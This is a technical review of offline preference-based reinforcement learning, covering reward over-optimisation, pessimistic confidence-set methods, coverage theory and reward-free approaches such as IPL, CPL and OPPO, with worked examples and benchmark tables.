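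### Can impossible behaviour still teach a reward?

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) learns rewards entirely from imagined trajectories. In its method, EARS, language models define a few features that might matter. For pandemic policy, these could include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. An imagined trajectory is just a random total for each feature, so many could never occur. EARS uses comparisons of these totals to learn how to weight each feature.

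Comparing outcomes can provide useful information even if no policy could achieve them exactly. For example, someone who accepts two more weeks of lockdown to prevent ten critical cases shows a trade-off they are willing to make. In tests on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, EARS needed substantially fewer scripted labels than a reward network trained on real trajectories.

This gives only limited support to LEASE. LEASE generates raw states, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got much worse results when they imagined trajectories in terms of raw observations instead of designed features. Their scripted labels also came from a function fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for evaluation, which may make EARS look better than it is. They have not tested whether people can judge outcomes that could never happen.

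RENEW instead uses preferences to correct the dynamics. Annotators choose the more *realistic* of two generated segments, so in the maze example they should reject the route through the wall. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a segment's log-probability under the transition model replaces its summed reward. Training on these choices makes realistic transitions more likely under the model. RENEW concentrates its queries where several transition models disagree.

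With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while choosing questions at random raised it to 93.2%. Such labels are an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch, however. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million to match 1,000 recorded transitions. They used a scripted teacher in small, simple environments and measured prediction errors, not whether a policy trained with the corrected model performs better.

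## Why can a policy fail when its reward model predicts preferences well?

Correcting a dynamics model removes routes that no agent could follow, but it does not help when every step of a route is possible and the reward model overrates one of them. An offline algorithm picks the behaviour with the highest learned return, which favours behaviour that the reward model overrates. Suppose ten routes are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The route with the highest score will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average. As training continues, the learned return can keep rising while the true return stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

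Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor predictor of policy failure because it averages over typical recordings, while a few extreme errors can determine which route gets the highest predicted reward. In one of Shin and colleagues' mazes, for example, a more accurate reward model did not lead to a better policy.

### One overrated step

Suppose a robot starts in room A or B, passes through C or D, and finishes in E or F. The archive contains four runs. The learned rewards are correct except for the step from D to E, which gets 6 instead of 2.

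| Recorded run | True rewards | True return | Learned rewards | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → C → E | 3 + 3 | 6 | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| A → D → F | 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| B → D → E | 5 + 2 | 7 | 5 + 6 | 11 |
| B → D → F | 5 + 0 | 5 | 5 + 0 | 5 |

The reward model ranks all six pairs of runs correctly. But an offline algorithm can stitch A → D to D → E, a route with a learned return of 7. The learned return for A → C → E is 6, so a robot starting in A will go through D. The true return of that route is 3, half the true return of going through C.

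Ordinary pessimism does not prevent this, because both steps are in the data. Labels from an error-free teacher do not prevent it either. Only one run contains the overrated step, and that run wins all its comparisons, so raising the step's score never contradicts a label. The error even improves the fit, since the loss for the comparison between B → D → E and A → C → E is 0.31 with the true rewards and 0.007 with the learned ones. Comparing the last steps alone would expose the error, because C → E has a higher true reward than D → E but a lower learned reward.

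The layout of this example comes from Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that such errors are common when a reward model trained on a small set of labels has to score a large archive.

### Tying the policy to whole recordings

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, limits stitching by training the policy partly to imitate whole recordings. Its policy network is a Decision Transformer, which predicts an action from recent states, recent actions, and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from the current step to the end of the recording. The network learns which actions preceded high and low returns. A user then gives it a high return as the target.

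In the example, the recorded runs from A have learned returns of 6 and 1. A network conditioned on a return of 6 will go to C, because no recorded run from A has the stitched route's return of 7. If the archive did contain a run A → D → E, the overrated step would mislead this network too. But annotators could then have compared that run with A → C → E.

Imitation alone also gives up useful stitching, so DTR trains a Q-function on the learned rewards and gradually adds it to the policy's loss:

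$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{\mathbb{E}|Q|}\times\frac{\text{current step}}{\text{total steps}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}$ is the squared error in predicting the recorded actions and states, and $\hat a_i$ is the policy's own action. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ makes the balance independent of the reward scale. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the policy first learns to imitate and later shifts towards actions with high Q-values.

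When the trained policy acts, it receives five target returns, ranging from half to twice the highest return in the dataset. It generates an action for each target and takes the action with the highest Q-value. This choice and the later part of training both depend on learned rewards, so DTR reduces harmful stitching but does not rule it out.

DTR also changes how scores from several reward networks are combined, by rescaling each network's scores before averaging them. Tu and colleagues found that a typical network gives different steps almost the same score, which makes learning harder. Rescaling the average instead would spread the scores out but also magnify errors.

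Suppose one network scores three steps 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Averaging the scores and then rescaling them to the range 0 to 1 gives 0, 1 and 0.52, which mostly reflects the second network's scores. Rescaling each network's scores before averaging gives 0, 0.75 and 0.75, so the second step, which only the second network rates highly, no longer scores above the third.

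The main tests used crowd workers' labels. The table gives averages over nine locomotion datasets and six simulated-hand datasets. "Transformer with Q-values" is an earlier offline algorithm that Tu and colleagues adapted to learned rewards.

| Tasks | IQL | Decision Transformer | Transformer with Q-values | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 73.3 | 67.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |
| Simulated hand | 38.1 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 49.1 |

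The Decision Transformer, which does little stitching, scored lower than IQL on locomotion, so avoiding stitching seems to do more harm than good there. On the hand tasks, the Decision Transformer scored slightly higher than IQL, and it also beat DTR on both pen datasets.

DTR's strongest published competitor on locomotion was Flow to Better, which scored 77.4. About 90% of DTR's lead comes from the three medium datasets, and more than half comes from hopper-medium alone, where DTR scored 90.7 and Flow to Better scored 61.9. On the medium-replay datasets, the lead averages only 1.4 points. Because even useless rewards can lead to high scores on hopper-medium, DTR's lead is weak evidence that it copes better with reward errors. The Flow to Better scores also come from its own paper, which used different human labels.

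The ablations support this more directly. Keeping the weight on Q-values constant lowered DTR's locomotion average from 82.9 to 79.6, and removing the reward normalisation lowered it to 80.3. The same normalisation made performance significantly worse with true rewards, so its benefit seems specific to learned rewards.

### Limiting the gaps between scores

Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, address the tendency of the reward model to become overconfident. With the usual loss, a larger gap between the preferred and rejected segments always improves the fit. STAR removes this incentive by replacing a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. The loss for a pair is then smallest when the gap in total reward is

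$$R_1-R_2=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The best gap is 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Beyond that point, training pulls the two totals together.

In the room example, B → D → E leads A → C → E by 5 points. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, training on this pair would reduce the lead to 2.2. If only the score of D → E changed, it would fall from 6 to 3.2. The stitched route would then have a learned return of 4.2, and the robot would correctly go through C. However, the same target applies to every pair with a clear preference, including the pair A → C → E and A → D → F, whose true returns differ by 5, so a large $\varepsilon$ distorts the reward. Bai and colleagues found that even 0.01 helped, and that tasks with more labels worked best with smaller values.

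STAR also limits overestimated values in policy training. It learns a conservative Q-function $Q_c$ whose targets use only recorded actions:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow \hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mathcal D}\Big[e^{Q_c(s',a')/\beta}\Big].$$

If the next state has two equally common actions with values 0 and 1, the logarithmic term gives 0.93 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.62 for $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the average, 0.5. A reference policy $\hat\pi$ then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q_c}$, and the main policy maximises

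$$Q(s,\pi(s))-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

where the second term measures how far the policy departs from the reference. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward departures.)

Bai and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, the conservative estimate never exceeds the ordinary optimal Q-value. Both use the learned reward, so the conservative estimate can still be too high if that reward overrates a recorded step. With a very small $\beta$ and no discounting, the stitched route in the example still has a value of 7. With $\beta=1$, its value drops to 5.9, just below the 6 for the route through C, because two of the three recorded runs through D went on to F. The same averaging over recorded runs would also undervalue a stitched route that was good.

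The offline tests used human labels from Kim and colleagues. In these tests, STAR trained its policy by weighted imitation of recorded actions, much as IQL does. Each row of the table shows an average over four datasets.

| Tasks | Plain pairwise baseline | Preference Transformer | DTR | STAR | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
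| Robot arm | 72.8 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 78.6 |

The paper reports a 29.7% improvement over state-of-the-art methods in the offline setting, but STAR leads DTR by about 5% on AntMaze and 3% on locomotion. STAR's standard deviations on the individual AntMaze datasets range from 10 to 17 points, so the two methods may be equally good on AntMaze.

Evidence for the mechanism comes from online learning. On a simulated running task with 100 scripted labels, STAR's return was 714. It fell to 609 without the bounded gaps, 580 without the policy penalty and 492 without either. On the same task, STAR overestimated the value of its policy by 7% and SURF by 32%. An online agent visits the states it overrates and can collect new labels there, so these results may not carry over to a fixed dataset. *OPRIDE* targets the same problem offline by lowering the discount factor for uncertain actions.

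### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A more principled repair is to keep every reward function that fits the labels well and choose a policy that does well under all of them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what such a method can guarantee. They find the reward function that makes the labels most probable, then form a confidence set $\mathcal R$ of all reward functions whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. Their policy solves

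$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the policy's expected return under $r$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference set of trajectories, such as the recordings. Subtracting the reference return matters because comparisons reveal only differences. Otherwise the worst case could depend on a constant that no label determines.

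Suppose the confidence set for the room example contains every reward from 2 to 6 for D → E, with the other rewards known. The reference is the average return of the two recorded runs from A, which is 3.5. The stitched route beats the reference by 3.5 points in the best case but falls 0.5 points short in the worst case. The route through C beats the reference by 2.5 points under every reward in the set, so the policy goes through C.

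The guarantee compares $\hat\pi$ with any target policy, including the best one. If the environment's dynamics are known, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$N$ is the number of labelled pairs, $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures how many essentially different reward functions the learner considers. Halving the possible shortfall takes four times as many labels.

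The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little people's choices reveal when one trajectory is far better than another. People choose the better trajectory almost every time whether the gap in return is 8 or 10, so their choices barely distinguish the two gaps. For the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 150 if returns range from 0 to 5, and about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. Since the bound depends on $\kappa^2$, this doubling of the range multiplies the required number of labels by about 21,000.

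### Coverage for comparisons

The remaining factor, $C$, measures coverage. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)$ be its error in the difference between the returns of two trajectories. Then

$$C=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0\sim\pi_{\text{target}},\,\tau_1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled pairs}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

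$C$ is large if a reward function can be nearly correct on the labelled pairs but very inaccurate about how the target policy compares with the reference. $C$ is zero if the target is the reference. Using the recorded behaviour as the reference therefore guarantees, with high probability, a policy at least as good as the recorded behaviour.

The archive must contain good trajectories, and the labels must connect them to the alternatives through comparisons. Suppose a robot's archive contains runs on stairs and on flat ground, but annotators only compare runs on the same terrain. Adding 10 points to the reward model's score for every run on stairs would change none of its predicted labels, so more labels of this kind could not determine whether the robot should take the stairs. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the two trajectories in each pair independently. A selection rule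 that favours similar segments could reintroduce it.

Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories also requires stronger coverage than ordinary offline learning does. Suppose the recorded policy chooses left or right at random at every step, while the best policy always goes left. At any single step, the best policy is twice as likely to go left as the recorded policy, a ratio of 2. For a trajectory of 10 steps, the ratio is $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and for 25 steps it is about 34 million. Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps isn't always enough to learn from trajectory comparisons. In their worst case, more labels do not shrink the gap between the learned policy and the best one. When the learner sees a reward for every step, coverage of single steps is enough.

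One alternative is to ask people to compare two actions in the same state. If their answers reflect how good each action is when followed by optimal behaviour, the method of Zhan and colleagues requires the data to cover only states and actions. The number of labels needed then depends on the largest possible advantage, which can be much smaller than the largest return. But annotators would have to foresee the consequences of each action, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues.

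### When coverage of single steps is enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a guarantee from coverage of single steps under additional assumptions. If each trajectory has one numerical label whose expected value is its total reward, the shortfall of their algorithm is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

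$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of trajectories and $C_{sa}$ is the largest single-step coverage ratio. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Doubling the length of the task can therefore require 16 times as many trajectories, compared with 8 times in the best known lower bound for step-by-step rewards.

Their upper bound for preference labels depends on $H$, $C_{sa}$ and $n$ in the same way, but is also multiplied by constants that describe the choice model. These constants cover returns from 0 to $H$, so they may grow with $H$, much as $\kappa$ does, and make the bound looser for long tasks than its explicit dependence on $H$ suggests. The matching lower bound applies only to numerical labels.

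The two theories probably differ because Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in every pair come from one policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. Suppose instead that every recorded run is either left-right or right-left, with equal odds, and that the second state does not reveal the first action. Both actions are common at both steps. A reward model can add 10 to left at the first step and subtract 10 from right at the second without changing the total for either run. It then scores left-left 10 points too high and right-right 10 points too low, but neither run is ever recorded. Under Ren and Xie's assumption, the second action would be independent of the first, so each of these runs would occur a quarter of the time and comparisons could expose the errors.

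A lemma makes this general. If $g(s,a)$ is the error of the reward model at a step, then for any target policy $\pi$ and recorded policy $\mu$ of this kind,

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\le H\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

A reward that accurately predicts the totals of recorded trajectories must therefore also accurately predict the target policy's expected total. Medium-replay and medium-expert datasets don't meet this condition exactly because they mix runs from different policies, so early actions can indicate which policy is acting and what it will do later.

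The proof also requires that the learner's function classes contain the true reward and can represent the value functions that arise during training. The total reward must be the sum of the rewards at each step. Ren and Xie show that if a run instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, learning can take exponentially many trajectories. For a 20-step task, their bound implies that more than 260,000 outcome-labelled trajectories may be needed to bring the expected shortfall in success probability below one eighth.

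### Making pessimism practical

Searching a whole confidence set for the worst reward is computationally hard in general. The APPO algorithm, from *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the set with a penalty. It starts from the fitted reward $\hat r$ and alternates between improving the policy and finding a reward that makes the policy look bad:

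$$\min_r\;V_r^\pi-V_r^\mu+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau_0)-r(\tau_1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau_0)-\hat r(\tau_1)\big]\Big|.$$

$V_r^\pi-V_r^\mu$ is the policy's advantage over the recorded behaviour. The penalty keeps $r$ close to the fitted reward on recorded pairs. In the room example, lowering the reward for D → E makes the stitched route look worse but adds a penalty for each pair that contains B → D → E exactly once.

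APPO avoids running the policy by learning a Q-function and deriving the reward from it, as the Q-value of a step minus the expected value of the next state. Its guarantee requires coverage of whole trajectories. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labelled pairs and up to 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to the dynamics. Their method, MCP, searches for an unfavourable reward and an unfavourable transition model, with a separate penalty for departing from each fitted version, and plans in the resulting model. Its bound on the shortfall halves with only four times as much data. However, one term in the bound depends on how well the data cover the intermediate policies MCP produces during training, so covering the best policy alone may not be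 enough.

Both papers used the Meta-World medium-replay recordings from Choi and colleagues. The table shows success rates (%) with 500 labels unless stated otherwise. The averages are calculated from the individual tasks.

| Task | Plain pairwise baseline | APPO | MCP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 10.1 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 88.3 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
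| Close a box | 29.1 | 18.2 | 7.2 | 93.4 |
| Turn a dial | 61.4 | 81.0 | 38.7 | 75.4 |
| Sweep off a table | 87.0 | 26.8 | 11.5 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into a hole | 28.4 | 24.1 | 33.1 | 78.8 |
| Open a drawer | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 79.3 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 98.5 |
| **Average** | 49.2 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 86.1 |
| **Average, 1,000 labels** | 50.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 86.1 |

APPO averages about 5 points more than the baseline, doing much better on the two button tasks but 60 points worse on sweeping off a table. MCP has the best average rank in Wang and Zhou's comparison but a lower average success rate than APPO, because ranks give a lead of one point the same weight as a lead of 75. Choi and colleagues' ranked lists averaged 74.8% on these recordings with 500 answers and ordinary IQL. Asking better questions seems to have helped much more than adding pessimism about the reward.

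MCP's scores also depend on tuning. With 1,000 labels, success at sweeping into a hole ranged from 20% to 34% as the reward penalty varied. The best setting for this task differed from the best for the drawer task, and the main results match those from each task's best setting. A purely offline learner could not have identified these settings.

There is some evidence that MCP's pessimism works as intended. MCP made little progress on the lever task without either penalty. When Wang and Zhou flipped a growing share of 1,000 labels on the drawer task, MCP's success fell more slowly than the baseline's.

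### Where the proofs stop

These guarantees assume that the learner can solve its optimisation problem, but neural networks are trained by gradient descent and may reach a poor solution. The version of APPO in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof because it uses the next recorded state instead of a transition model. Tu and colleagues' theorem covers planning against the worst reward in a confidence set, whereas DTR averages its reward networks.

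The bounds are too loose to show how many labels a real task needs. Experiments with neural networks use a few hundred labels, but Zhan and colleagues' bound, even without its constants and logarithms, requires more than 200,000 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 point. That figure is for a reward that is a weighted sum of just ten known features, with returns between 0 and 5 and a coverage factor of 1.

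The proofs also assume that labels follow a known choice model, usually Bradley-Terry. In the Meta-World tests, the scripted teacher's labels don't follow such a model because the teacher never makes mistakes, so these tests show how the algorithms perform when the theorems' assumptions don't hold.

A wrong choice model is more serious with human labels. If people judge decisions by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the true reward may lie outside the confidence set. Collecting more labels would then narrow the set around the wrong reward, and a policy that is safe for every reward in the set could still perform badly under the true reward.

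## Is a separate reward model needed?

Pessimism limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but some researchers remove the model instead. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi et al., 2023) calls a single number per step an information bottleneck, especially in tasks where an action's value depends on what came before. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) objects to training in two stages because errors in the reward model spread to the Q-function and then to the policy. A reward network also has its own settings to tune. It underfits the labels with too little training and overfits them with too much, and finding the right amount usually requires setting aside some of the scarce labels.

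The bottleneck argument applies to tasks that depend on history, like the hopper's double backflip. It doesn't apply when sums of per-step rewards explain people's preferences, because those rewards are then enough to rank every possible policy, and the learner needs nothing more. Several methods presented as avoiding a reward model still rely on per-step rewards, so they address only the second objection.

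### Using the labels as rewards

The simplest alternative, *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives every step of a preferred segment a reward of $+1$ and every step of a rejected segment a reward of $-1$, then runs any offline algorithm on these segments. Xu and colleagues prove that if no state-action pair appears twice and rewards must lie between $-1$ and $1$, no other rewards fit the preferences better. This is because the labels create the largest gap the limits allow between the two segments' total rewards. For two 20-step segments, the totals are $20$ and $-20$.

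However, a perfect fit to the labels gives little information about which steps mattered. If an annotator prefers "reach, grasp" to "idle, idle", reaching and grasping both get $+1$. The offline algorithm then has to average rewards across segments, which a reward model would otherwise do. If a kind of step appears four times in preferred segments and once in a rejected one, its average reward is $(4-1)/5=0.6$. The method also gives no rewards to segments that nobody compared, so most of the archive goes unused.

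Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, using 20-step segments and noisy scripted labels. Binary rewards averaged 65.2, compared with 56.2 for a fitted reward model and 85.0 for the true rewards of the same steps. On the medium-expert datasets, binary rewards did as well as the true ones (99.9 versus 98.9), perhaps because the labels only had to separate expert clips from mediocre ones. On the medium-replay datasets, binary rewards averaged 41.7 and the true rewards 77.4. The comparison did not include a constant reward as a control.

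### Reading the reward out of a Q-function

Inverse preference learning (IPL), the method of Hejna and Sadigh, starts from the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

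For a given policy and environment, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so there is no need to learn both. If an action has a Q-value of 5, the next state has an average value of 4 and $\gamma=0.9$, the implied reward is $5-3.6=1.4$. IPL puts the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the Q-function until these rewards fit the labels. It alternates this step with IQL's update of $V$, which can use the whole archive and moves $V$ towards the value of the better recorded actions.

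The constant that preference labels leave undetermined becomes a bigger problem here. With $\gamma=0.99$, adding 1 to every implied reward raises every Q-value by 100, and the preference loss does not stop the values from growing. IPL therefore adds a penalty on the square of the implied rewards, which keeps them near zero. Without this penalty, IPL's score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

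Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under ideal conditions, IPL converges to the best policy for the reward function that minimises the preference loss plus the penalty. A two-stage method with the same penalty would have the same target policy, so any advantage of IPL must come from easier training.

The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. On eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets with Kim and colleagues' human labels, IPL averaged 79.2, while a carefully tuned per-step reward network with IQL averaged 83.7. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2. On five Meta-World tasks, IPL's average success rate was lower than the reward network's with 500 labels (40.7% compared with 44.0%) but higher with 4,000 (62.6% compared with 60.3%). IPL can be unstable because its implied rewards keep changing while the policy learns from them, and its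 performance often peaked before the end of training.

Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, also fit a value function to the preferences. They replace the usual loss for training Q-values with a "value alignment loss", which substantially improved learning from preferences in an ablation. They prove that halving the acceptable shortfall takes four times as much data. Their method consistently outperformed strong baselines on continuous control tasks and adds no settings for preference learning.

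### Fitting the policy directly

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the value function as well. They assume that people judge segments by regret, so labels carry information about the optimal advantage of each action. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its actions random, the advantage has a simple relation to the optimal policy:

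$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore uses the policy's own log-probabilities as advantages. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+}+e^{\lambda S^-}},\qquad S^\pm=\sum_{\sigma^\pm}\gamma^t\,\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Suppose $\alpha=\gamma=\lambda=1$. If the policy's probabilities for the preferred segment's actions multiply to 0.2, and those for the rejected segment's actions multiply to 0.05, the predicted preference is $0.2/(0.2+0.05)=0.8$. Halving both products leaves the prediction at 0.8, so the policy could shift probability to actions that no recording contains without increasing the loss. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 discourages this. With $\lambda=0.5$, the prediction is $0.2/(0.2+\sqrt{0.05})\approx0.47$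 before halving and 0.39 after, so the same shift increases the loss.

CPL also avoids the problem of the undetermined constant. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so training can't add the same amount to every advantage. The policy also can't exploit errors by repeating a rewarding loop, because CPL never maximises a sum of learned rewards.

But CPL doesn't calculate where an action leads, so it depends on the annotator to consider the consequences. In the main experiments, a scripted teacher did this using the Q-function of an agent that had learned to succeed every time. Labels based on summed reward could cause CPL to penalise good actions. For example, a hopper that stumbles and recovers skilfully earns less reward than one that runs smoothly, so its segment loses the comparison and training makes the recovery less likely.

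Hejna and colleagues recorded policies that succeeded about half the time on six Meta-World tasks. With 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments, CPL beat a reward model with IQL on five of the six. CPL did even better with 2,500 segments when the teacher compared every pair, but this required about 3.1 million comparisons. A person could produce them all by ranking the segments, which would take about 25,000 answers. With camera images as input and 10,000 comparisons, the two methods did about equally well, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours rather than 16.5 and had 2.1 million parameters rather than 9.6 million.

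Kim and colleagues collected 100 or 500 human labels per dataset. To apply CPL to them, Hejna and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label pairs from the rest of the archive. Across four locomotion datasets, CPL averaged 84.8, compared with 80.1 for the per-step reward network and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. CPL did worst on walker2d-medium-replay, where it scored 48.3 and the per-step network scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the annotator for that dataset followed a set of rules rather than judging by regret.

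An, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the classifier in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. They argue that predicting preferences is easier than inferring rewards because the data includes labels for preferences but not for the reward at each step. Their first classifier gave very different answers for almost identical segments, so they added a penalty that keeps its prediction near 0.5 when two segments from the same recording largely overlap.

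Their method, DPPO, then trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments than the rejected ones. It measures the distance between a policy and a segment of $H$ steps by the average difference between their actions:

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert.$$

The loss has the same form as CPL's, with $-d$ in place of $S$. An and colleagues report that DPPO matched or beat the existing methods on every task with 100 to 500 human labels. On high-dimensional tasks, it also beat offline algorithms that used the true reward. But DPPO still has two stages, and a wrong label from the classifier can degrade the policy just as a wrong reward can.

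### Searching for a behaviour to imitate

Offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), by Kang and colleagues, addresses the bottleneck argument more directly. An encoder compresses each recorded trajectory into a list of numbers $z$, called its context, and a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory from that context. Since the encoder takes the whole trajectory as input, the context can capture properties that no per-step reward could, such as the number of completed rotations.

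OPPO then searches for a context $z^*$ that is closer to the contexts of preferred trajectories ($z^+$) than to those of rejected ones ($z^-$). It minimises

$$\max\big(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert-\lVert z^*-z^-\rVert+m,\;0\big),$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. With $m=1$, distances of 1 and 3 give a loss of 0, because $z^*$ is already close enough to the preferred trajectory. Distances of 2 and 1.5 give a loss of 1.5. The labels also adjust the encoder, so that trajectories of similar quality end up near each other. When training ends, the policy acts with $z^*$ as its context. A Decision Transformer works in a similar way, but a user has to choose its target return.

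On nine D4RL locomotion datasets with scripted labels, OPPO averaged 79.7. A Decision Transformer averaged 75.9 with a learned reward and 79.4 with the true one. OPPO's policy averaged only 64.7 when given the context of the best recorded trajectory instead of $z^*$, so the search for $z^*$ helped. OPPO needed many labels to get these results. On the three hopper datasets, its average fell from 94.4 with 50,000 labels to 83.6 with 500, mostly because its score on the medium-replay dataset fell from 88.9 to 68.5.

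OPPO also did well with Kim and colleagues' human labels, averaging 95.6 on four locomotion datasets (versus 83.7 for Preference Transformer) and 88.8 on four robot-arm datasets (versus 74.7).

### Learning what is possible before learning what is preferred

The methods so far get most of their information about the task from a small set of labels. Yang and colleagues first use the unlabelled archive to learn where different behaviours lead. They learn the successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of future visits to each state after taking an action and then following a given policy. If an action leads to 3 discounted visits to a state with reward 2 and 5 to states with no reward, its Q-value is $3\times2+5\times0=6$. The visits don't depend on the reward, so the same predictions can serve many tasks.

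A table of visits between all states would be far too large, so the method approximates it with two networks:

$$M(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s').$$

$B$ describes the state visited, $F$ describes where an action leads, and the vector $z$ specifies the task. For a known reward, $z$ is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the offline dataset. The Q-value is then $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value.

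When only preferences are available, the method averages $B$ over the steps of each segment to get $z^+$ for the preferred one and $z^-$ for the rejected one. It then looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)}+e^{\text{sim}(z,z^-)}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This search involves only a few hundred numbers, so it is much simpler than training a network. The full method also fine-tunes $F$ and $B$ during the search.

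Yang and colleagues say this removes the need for a reward model. However, they derive the loss by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the features in $B$, and $B(s)^\top z$ gives a reward for any state, up to scale. The method can therefore be seen as fitting a very small reward model on top of features learned without labels.

They tested it with 2,000 scripted labels on Control Suite recordings of an agent that explored without a task. The table shows average returns over four tasks for each body. The last two columns show results with the same learned representation, first using a separately fitted Bradley-Terry reward and then using the direct search and fine-tuning.

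| Body | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | LiRE | Representation, fitted reward | Representation, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202.2 | 250.7 | 276.4 | 313.4 | 536.6 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 242.3 | 247.5 | 253.8 | 232.5 | 600.6 | 794.5 |
| Quadruped | 309.1 | 569.3 | 631.1 | 378.7 | 714.1 | 846.9 |

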